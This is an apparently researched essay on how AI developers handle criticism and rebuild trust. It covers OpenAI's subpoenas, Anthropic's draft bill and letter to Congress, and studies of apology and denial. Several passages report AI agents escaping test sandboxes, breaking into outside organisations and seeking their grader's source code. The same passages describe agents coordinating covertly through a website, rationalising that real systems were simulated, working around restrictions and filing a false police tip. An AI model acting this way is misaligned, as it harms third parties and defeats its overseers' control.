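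Other research is less encouraging. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people gave less support to movements that used extreme protests. Radicals may therefore help their moderate allies while damaging their own standing. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found no consistent benefit from having an armed group on the same side, and some evidence that it reduced participation.

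These researchers measured money, attitudes or the success of political campaigns, but not whether the target of the protest behaved better. Critics of AI developers want a few companies to act more safely. The experiments also give little support to critics who use harsh language, because the effects came from tactics and nobody tested exaggerated accusations. PauseAI's demand for a halt probably wouldn't, by itself, make METR look more reasonable.

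The AI safety movement's own history is ambiguous. In his conversation with the policy worker, Habryka recalled that for years people working on AI policy had urged others not to talk publicly about extinction, for fear of looking like clowns. In 2023 several groups ignored this advice and published open letters. He thought the letters had moved governments, though he admitted that the release of ChatGPT might have done so instead. Either way, the signatories were saying what they believed, which is a better reason to speak than hoping to make someone else look moderate.

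### Heated rhetoric and violence

The attack on Sam Altman in April 2026 intensified an argument about how people talk about AI developers. Some people think that saying executives are about to kill everyone could encourage violence. Others reply that the warnings are sincere, that harsh words aren't violence, and that senior researchers inside the companies say much the same thing, as Hubinger did. One attack is very weak evidence about the effect of rhetoric, since millions of people hear the same warnings and almost none of them attack anyone.

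Critics can be careful without understating the danger. Stop AI's organiser announced the sit-in at OpenAI as peaceful and said the group refuses to work with any activist who plans anything else. A writer who believes AI could cause human extinction can say so, direct the criticism at a company's decisions, and tell frightened readers about something lawful they can do, such as contacting a legislator or joining a peaceful protest.

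## Answering criticism as a developer

A developer can answer critics with silence, denial, doubts about their motives, legal pressure, a reasoned reply or a concession, and often combines several of these. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the computing power OpenAI had promised its superintelligence team, so most readers know only the account of the people who complained. Anthropic's initial silence about the MisAnthropic Statement is easier to defend, because the signatories hadn't asked it to do anything specific.

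A flat denial can be useful if it is specific enough for critics to check. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an appeal to Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. Some people accused it of wanting to protect its own closed models from competition. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban. If he had, a critic could refute him with one quotation. But he could still favour milder restrictions that helped his business, so the denial didn't settle whether he had a commercial motive.

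### Sam Altman and Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on OpenAI's six-person board, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper examined how governments and companies can use costly acts to make their intentions believable. A few pages compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Toner and her co-authors credited OpenAI for the safety report it published with GPT-4, but thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the report by speeding up the AI race. They praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

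According to The New York Times, Altman told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman's complaint was reasonable, because a director can raise her doubts in the boardroom and a regulator might quote what she publishes. But OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors, so Toner had more reason than an ordinary director to speak publicly. Altman could also have disputed the comparison, since OpenAI had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

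He tried to get her off the board instead. According to the New Yorker, he approached directors individually, and when they compared these conversations, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Someone who knew his side of the story told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him when the dispute over the paper began. His response to the paper gave them another example of the lack of candor they already suspected. Toner left the board when Altman returned. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of its products.

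### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Two years later, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, saying it had strayed from its nonprofit mission. OpenAI was also trying to restructure itself, and many nonprofits objected. It sent at least seven of them subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. They included Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

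*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It also asked Encode for communications about its support for SB 53, a California law on safety reporting that OpenAI had lobbied against. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home at dinnertime, and that OpenAI was demanding his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for details of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

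Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was fair to ask whether he had paid for it. Musk had also funded the Future of Life Institute in its early years.

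But opposing the restructuring was poor evidence of coordination with Musk. Suppose an independent AI safety group would object 80% of the time, and one secretly working for Musk would object 95% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that a group was working for Musk should raise that to only about 6% after learning that the group had objected. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that received no subpoena, told Zeff that much of the movement was also very critical of Musk's company, xAI.

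The demands also went well beyond Kwon's question. He could have asked each group for a sworn statement of any money or instructions from Musk or Meta. Encode's messages about SB 53 had little to do with Musk's lawsuit but would have been very useful to a company lobbying against the bill. Kwon's justification is therefore inadequate for much of what OpenAI demanded. But lawyers habitually ask for more than they need, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

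Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his whole career by commenting, then said "this doesn't seem great". He kept his job and became the company's chief futurist in 2026. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it reflects poorly on the company that he thought he was taking a risk.

Many nonprofit leaders would talk to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. A small group can suffer this kind of harm even if it never has to hand over any documents.

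OpenAI gained little from the subpoenas that outsiders can see. California had already enacted SB 53. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, and nothing in the public record suggests that the subpoenas uncovered a campaign directed by Musk. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #169* that a court dismissed Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to bring it. Calvin kept criticising developers, including Anthropic a year later.

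### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In the same week that Kwon defended the subpoenas, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, questioned Anthropic's motives for warning about AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay about his fears, describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made". Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks claimed that Anthropic was frightening people into passing laws that would overload start-ups with paperwork.

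Kwon made the same inference about the nonprofits, and some critics make it about Anthropic's old promise to pause. Each saw that someone might gain from a statement and concluded that the speaker didn't mean it. But people who sincerely fear AI would also ask for laws, and some would benefit from those laws.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they warn about AI. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company was hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Shapira's criticism would apply even if every warning were sincere, so it is harder for Anthropic to answer than an accusation of faking.

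People could check Sacks's version, because a law designed to bury start-ups should apply to them. Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Zeff added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government.

Amodei responded within days to the charge that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of AI to win favourable rules. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, which addressed the charge directly. He also listed Anthropic's areas of agreement with the administration, including its defence contract and its praise for President Trump's AI plan. 404 Media described this part as grovelling. It might reassure an official who thought Anthropic disloyal, but it was irrelevant to the charge.

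The argument continued after the reply. In August 2026 Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) responded in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares. Amodei has accepted that the public is suspicious of the whole industry. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

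### The letter to Congress that Anthropic walked back

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's set-up had left them connected. Anthropic classified the incidents as operational rather than alignment failures, meaning that the fault lay in the test and not in the models' dispositions. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

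Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic's own researchers had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what is driving its behaviour, so in question 16 the members asked whether the company had checked the models' stated belief in any way other than reading that reasoning.

Anthropic replied in a letter on 24 August. It told Congress, in a sentence Calvin later quoted, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company named two alignment problems as well as the operational one: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher,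 said publicly that the letter had been a mistake and didn't reflect the company's best understanding.

Casar (2026) told Anthropic on 2 September that its reply was insufficient. The company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. He also cited evidence against Anthropic's conclusion from its own letter, which reported that one model, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself" that they weren't. Casar's office published a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had also withheld its logs, though it had by then released a full technical report on its own incident.

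About a week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from different points in the incident, editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

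The company also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It said it should have avoided "such strong claims" about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said.

Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a good excuse for the July report but a poor one for the August letter. Anthropic had two weeks to write the letter, and the members of Congress it was answering had already pointed out the flaw. The sentence in the letter may be literally true, because Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. But a member of Congress would have taken it to mean that the models weren't misaligned, and Anthropic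 was about to publish the opposite conclusion.

The people who wrote to Congress may have preferred the kinder interpretation, which the people studying the transcripts had abandoned. That seems more likely than a plan to deceive Congress, since the company contradicted the letter so soon. Anthropic could clear this up by saying who approved the letter and what they knew at the time.

### The leaked draft bill

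Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the terms. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing a catastrophe, which the draft defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

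The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. So the dispute was largely about whether the draft counted as a strong federal law.

Calvin thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave people less protected than they already were. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he objected most to the combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model. The other required the Commerce Department to show that only a suspension would prevent an imminent catastrophe, and required the judge to consider the harm to the developer. Alex Bores,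 the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June proposals, although the company had said that Congress shouldn't override the states for anything less than those proposals.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He also suggested a good-faith reason to limit emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular developer could abuse them. Anthropic had cause to worry about that, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, and in June the government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

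Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it sought heavy rules that would crush its smaller rivals. The draft better fits another kind of capture, in which a company seeks lenient rules for itself. The bill would spare small companies, and its critics complained that it was too gentle on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Readers can tell from a bill's text, but not from spending alone, whether a company wants stricter or weaker laws.

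### Anthony Cimino's response

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. He organised his reply around four criticisms, and Mowshowitz went through it point by point.

- **State laws.** He said any override should be narrow, and promised to revise the draft so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.
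- **Blocking a model.** He defended the need to convince a judge, comparing it to the rules for urgent dangers in workplaces, but agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
- **Risk thresholds.** He explained that Anthropic had copied them from Californian law, and thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.
- **The summer's incidents.** He pointed out that the draft already let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and promised further proposals on evaluators and on the pace of development.

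Mowshowitz had a good answer to the comparison with workplaces. Under that law, officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the dangerous activity stops before anyone argues the case. He also objected that the break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen below the draft's thresholds and triggered nothing. He may be right that it would not have triggered blocking, but by Cimino's account developers would have had to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

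Cimino made one definite promise and otherwise mostly offered explanations and further discussion. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's June framework, which doesn't explain why parts of the draft were weaker. Mowshowitz found that Cimino also hadn't answered his larger question, which was why a company founded for safety would open with a compromise when bills tend to get weaker as they pass through Congress.

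### Amodei's reply to nine charges

Calvin then broadened his complaint, listing nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz summarises them, fall into three groups.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for the industry to slow down |
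| Dropping the promise to pause; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| The letter to Congress; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

He began by calling Calvin's criticism constructive and honest, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. OpenAI, which had suspected Calvin of working with Musk, had sent him a subpoena.

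Amodei also tied the first group to his "race to the top", which he thinks works far better if Anthropic is at the front. People who agree will see the chips and computing power as something Anthropic must accept to have influence, while others will see a company speeding up a race that it calls dangerous. In his reply, Amodei at least identifies the point of disagreement, but he doesn't explain why spending that began before his call for a slowdown should continue after it.

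His defence of the second group resembles Holden Karnofsky's argument that the old promise to pause was badly designed. Flexibility may justify changing a rule, but it is a weaker reason for having no binding rule on the internal use of models. Several of that year's incidents happened during internal use.

Much of the rest listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. It had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Its filters against biological weapons blocked so much legitimate work that biologists joked about them and competitors cited them to sell their own products. It had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to release them generally, probably giving up much of its lead. Amodei thought these acts far outweighed Calvin's list.

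Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei had replied at such length and agreed that the downsides were real. But he thought other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of these cases. He also noted that the concession was limited, because Amodei seemed to regard a few mistakes of this kind as normal and to think that a company that never made any would be too cautious.

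That is fair as far as it goes, but the question is then whether the mistakes lean one way. The letter and the draft bill both erred in Anthropic's favour, and the comment about second place arguably did too. If errors were equally likely to go either way, three would all favour Anthropic one time in eight, and Calvin picked these cases because they looked bad, so they establish very little alone. But Anthropic's good deeds, such as its strict filters on biology, are evidence about its priorities and don't help explain why it gave Congress the more favourable diagnosis.

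### What research on boycotts predicts

In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King studied how companies defended their image in 221 boycotts of American companies announced between 1990 and 2005. They counted the companies' "prosocial claims", or public statements about their good works and values. Companies made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began. The increase was larger for boycotts with more press coverage, for companies with better reputations, and for companies that had already been making many such claims. McDonnell and King think companies do this to dilute the bad news. In King's earlier work on boycotts over the same period, only about a quarter won a concession.

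In autumn 2026, Anthropic was the sort of company they describe, with a strong reputation for safety, a long habit of talking about it and a great deal of bad press. As expected, Amodei responded with a list of good deeds, but he also conceded three of nine points. Anthropic also published more about safety after its hacking incidents, and much of that material made the company look worse. A researcher who only counted statements would have mistaken those admissions for image management.

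Altman's attempt to remove Toner and OpenAI's subpoenas don't fit the pattern, since neither was an effort to look good. A study of public statements wouldn't detect them, just as it would miss any threat that a company made in private. These few cases are also a weak test, because people remember them for being unusual. A better test would take every major criticism of the leading developers over several years and count the criticized developer's safety announcements in the month before and the month after. An increase from four announcements to nine would look like dilution if only one of the nine dealt with the criticism, but if six did, the developer might simply be answering it.

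### Recognising a substantive answer

An outsider can start by numbering the critic's claims and marking whether the developer accepted each one, disputed it with a reason or ignored it. Politeness shouldn't count, and neither should length. A few other signs help:

- The developer answers the actual charge. Amodei's point that SB 53 exempts small companies did this, while his praise for the president's AI plan did not.
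- It releases evidence that could hurt it. Anthropic's publication of the Mythos 5 transcript lets other researchers dispute its analysis, but the company had earlier asked Congress to accept its diagnosis without the logs.
- It tells every audience the same thing. If lawmakers hear a milder account than readers of the company's technical reports, someone is managing appearances, even if each sentence is defensible.
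- It asks about a critic's funding only as far as the funding matters, and still deals with the criticism. Even if Musk had paid for every page of Encode's brief, OpenAI would have needed an answer to the arguments in it.
- It corrects a false statement where people first read it. A correction in a long technical post may never reach the members of Congress who received the original letter.
- It names a change that outsiders can look for later, preferably with a date.

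Cimino's response does only moderately well on the last of these. He promised policies on the pace of AI development "in the coming months", and in November Amodei called for a law requiring a wait between models. The promised revision on state laws is easier to judge, because anyone with the October draft can compare it with the next one line by line.

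## Repairing trust after a broken promise or a concealed fact

Even a thorough answer may fail to convince people whom a developer has already misled. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022) reviews four decades of research on repairing trust. It counts any rise in trust above its level just after the offence as repair, but calls the repair complete only when trust is back to its level before the offence. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) compares six ways of restoring trust and concludes that none can be relied on alone.

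### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter said the applicant had been accused, in her last job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. For some students, the accusation was that she hadn't known the rules, and for others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and promising that it wouldn't happen again, or denied everything and blamed office politics.

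In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same videos and then read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her. The first two rows come from a pilot study with 71 other students, so comparisons with them are rough.

| Willingness to hire (1 to 7) | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of doing it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
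| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 |
| After the accusation, before she replied | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| After she apologised | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| After she denied it | 4.22 | 4.45 |
| She apologised, then a ruling found her guilty | 4.21 | 4.07 |
| She denied it, then a ruling found her guilty | 2.85 | 2.82 |

When a job candidate was accused of deliberate cheating, a denial restored about 86% of the lost willingness to hire and an apology 55%. When the accusation was ignorance, an apology restored 64% and a denial 48%. Kim and colleagues think this is because competent people sometimes do poor work, so one admitted mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. They think people assume that honest people never cheat, and so treat a confession to one deliberate act as proof of bad character. Fuoli and colleagues note that other experiments on trust between individuals have also found that an apology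 can reduce trust more than a denial does.

Kim and colleagues worried that this looks like advice to lie, because students who learned that the applicant had cheated on purpose rated her integrity about the same whether she had denied it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). But compared with confessing, denial raised students' willingness to hire her by 0.88 of a point if the truth never came out (4.45 − 3.57) and lowered it by 1.25 points if it did (4.07 − 2.82). On those figures, which mix two groups of students, a guilty person gains from denial only if the chance of discovery is below 41% (0.88 divided by the sum of 0.88 and 1.25). A company whose former employees have copies of the documents probably faces a higher chance than that.

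The applicant's tax return was the same in both versions, and only the explanation differed. Anyone who has done something wrong therefore gains a good deal if other people see it as a mistake.

### Bad acts and lies

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how trust recovers over time. In each of seven rounds of the trust game, 262 students chose whether to keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $18. Each student had the same partner throughout. The partner was actually following a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Students were told the partner's supposed choice even in rounds when they kept their money.

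Half the students also received false notes before the first two rounds, each saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some students received a promise that the partner would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some neither.

Among students who had received no false notes, the promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. The advantage fell to 35 points in the fourth round and 15 in the fifth, and eventually disappeared, because the other students also began to trust a partner who kept returning the money. The apology alone had no significant effect.

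The false notes did more lasting damage. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the notes lowered the long-run share of students who passed their money by 37 percentage points, even though the partner otherwise behaved identically. The notes also reduced the effect of the later promise from 58 points to about 7.

Lying earned more at first because more students handed over their money. In the first two rounds, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round, compared with $8.53 for one who kept the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have averaged $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48, so the liar would have lost the early gain by the third honest round.

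The paper's conclusion that trust "never fully recovers" after deception is too strong. The long-run figure is projected from a few rounds and has a standard error of 17 points, so the true loss could be small or very large. The apology was also poor, because it didn't mention or explain the lies and offered no compensation.

Still, when judging developers, it is useful to distinguish a bad act from a bad act accompanied by a lie. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, which should do less lasting damage than leaving the promise on its website while ignoring it. The students also had an advantage over most critics because they saw every honest act by their partner.

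### Four stages for an organisation

An organisation can do things that an individual can't, such as replacing its leaders or inviting an auditor in. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Immediate response: acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and deal with any cause that is already clear.
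2. Diagnosis: find out what went wrong across the whole organisation and publish the findings.
3. Reform: apologise for what the diagnosis revealed, compensate the people harmed and change whatever allowed the failure.
4. Evaluation: check whether the changes worked, and correct them if they didn't.

In a practical guide, Dietz and Gillespie allow 24 to 72 hours for the immediate response. They advise against denial where guilt is likely, and suggest delaying a full apology until the organisation knows what it is responsible for. A diagnosis can come too late, but a rushed one may blame the wrong people or miss a cause, and the organisation then has to correct itself in public.

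Denial looks much less attractive here than in the tax experiment, because many employees know what happened and any of them can expose a false account. Gillespie and Dietz also expect that, after dishonesty, rules that prevent a repetition will repair trust better than displays of good character, which dishonest people can fake. They expect voluntary rules to earn more trust than imposed ones. The different parts of an organisation also have to be consistent, because a new ethics code achieves little if managers still promote people who hit their targets by any means.

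Gillespie and Dietz proposed a theory about employees' trust in their employer. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey later applied similar ideas to a British utility after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. Their paper, *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, discusses the merits of open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and reform.

### Siemens after the bribery scandal

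The bribery scandal at Siemens, the German engineering company, is a good test of whether outsiders and employees respond in the same way. Police raided its headquarters in November 2006, and investigators found more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments. The company had been bribing officials for over three decades. The chief executive and the chairman denied knowing about the bribery, but both left in 2007. The affair cost Siemens about $2.5 billion in fines, back taxes and fees, according to *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015).

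Eberl and colleagues list 43 measures that Siemens took in response. Siemens appointed a chief executive from outside, built up a compliance department of almost 900 people, offered an amnesty to staff who came forward and punished about 500 others. It also accepted an outside monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel. The most common measure was changing the company's rules, which it did 13 times.

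The researchers then analysed 458 newspaper articles for signs of trust. Shareholders and other outsiders seemed to regain their trust from 2008, and they liked the strict new rules. Employees never regained their trust in the same way. They complained that the rules were unworkable, especially a ten-page guide to gifts and invitations. Siemens began adjusting its rules within weeks of issuing the guide and was still loosening them in 2011.

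Judged by the four stages, Siemens's immediate response was poor, but its diagnosis and reforms were thorough, and it evaluated the results, with Waigel's reports as an outside check. The case doesn't prove that the rules restored trust, because outsiders may have been reassured mainly by the American authorities, who had required the monitor. Newspaper quotations are also a crude measure of what thousands of employees thought.

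### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff for life from disparaging the company, and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised on social media within about a day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

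A few days later, Piper published internal documents. They included papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. In messages among the documents, the company pressed people to sign quickly and warned them about their equity.

Some critics then called the apology itself deceptive. In the tax experiment's terms, Altman had apologised for a failure of competence and denied any intent, which is the most effective reply as long as nothing contradicts the denial. His signature seemed to contradict it, but chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so it shows only that he could have known. Critics also objected that, whatever he knew, he had stressed that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, although a threat can silence people without being carried out. He also said little about how the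 agreements had already kept people silent.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. This was better than Altman's apology and his first offer, which had left each former employee to contact him even though they might want to criticise him.

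OpenAI responded quickly and made a substantial reform, but it didn't publish a diagnosis covering who wrote the provisions, which executives understood them, or how many people had kept quiet because of them. Such an account might have settled whether Altman's apology was honest. Without one, some critics decided that nothing he said could persuade them of his good faith. The company's subpoenas to its critics in 2025 made the distrust worse.

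### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic too had made secret non-disparagement agreements with some employees. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied within days. He said the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

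Anthropic's offence was smaller, because its staff didn't face losing what they had already earned. Its admission was also more direct than Altman's, since McCandlish described the practice as company policy instead of something its leaders hadn't known about. But he regretted only that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic, answered that his own agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it. He added that McCandlish might not have known.

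The timing is less flattering to Anthropic. It had started removing the clauses after OpenAI's scandal but before Habryka's post, and it made no public announcement at the time. People who had signed the old agreements most needed to know about the change, and editing new contracts did nothing for them.

Anthropic's remedy also left a gap that OpenAI's didn't. A promise not to enforce an agreement against people with safety concerns leaves open who decides what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, might reasonably have asked for a written release first. Nanda said Anthropic had released him from his agreement, so the company was willing to do this at least once.

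### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was late to disclose the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, doing so a week after Hugging Face had detected it. OpenAI later published a long report and invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes how much the situation had changed by September.

Over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents used at least one previously unknown software flaw to escape environments meant to isolate them. One agent led the break-in at Hugging Face, and about 700 followed. OpenAI at first indicated that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but outside investigators found that they already had a way to cheat and that most of those involved were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them. At most six agents considered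 alerting a human, and none did.

A company's account can grow without a cover-up, because investigators usually find more as they look, and nobody would want OpenAI to have waited until September to tell the public anything. OpenAI's mistake was to offer an explanation before the diagnosis could support one. Anthropic made the same mistake that month, when it classified its own break-ins as operational failures. Either company could have announced the facts it had, listed what it hadn't yet examined and called any explanation provisional.

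Two other incidents are harder to excuse. Agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which some researchers consider more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave few details and didn't bring in outside investigators. Another group of researchers found that a swarm of agents, probably a separate one, had escaped onto the internet starting in May and coordinated through the comments on a German website. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond when NPR asked about it.

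If those researchers are right, OpenAI skipped the immediate response for the German website. Its diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack was serious, but the outside check on it was weak. The investigators called their own review brief, and OpenAI had shared only limited data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied so heavily on AI to analyse the attack.

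The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations afterward while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the Hugging Face attack in detail, since NPR found that the incidents fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research complained that the public relies on developers to assess such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, but that developers were doing neither. A developer may miss an incident through lack of ability or keep quiet about it through lack of integrity, and these failures need different repairs. Outsiders can't tell which one occurred unless they know when the company found out.

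### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's next disclosure shows why those dates are important. On 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

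The tip ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. The police were less relaxed, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That figure combines two intervals:

total delay = time until the developer notices + time until it tells the people affected

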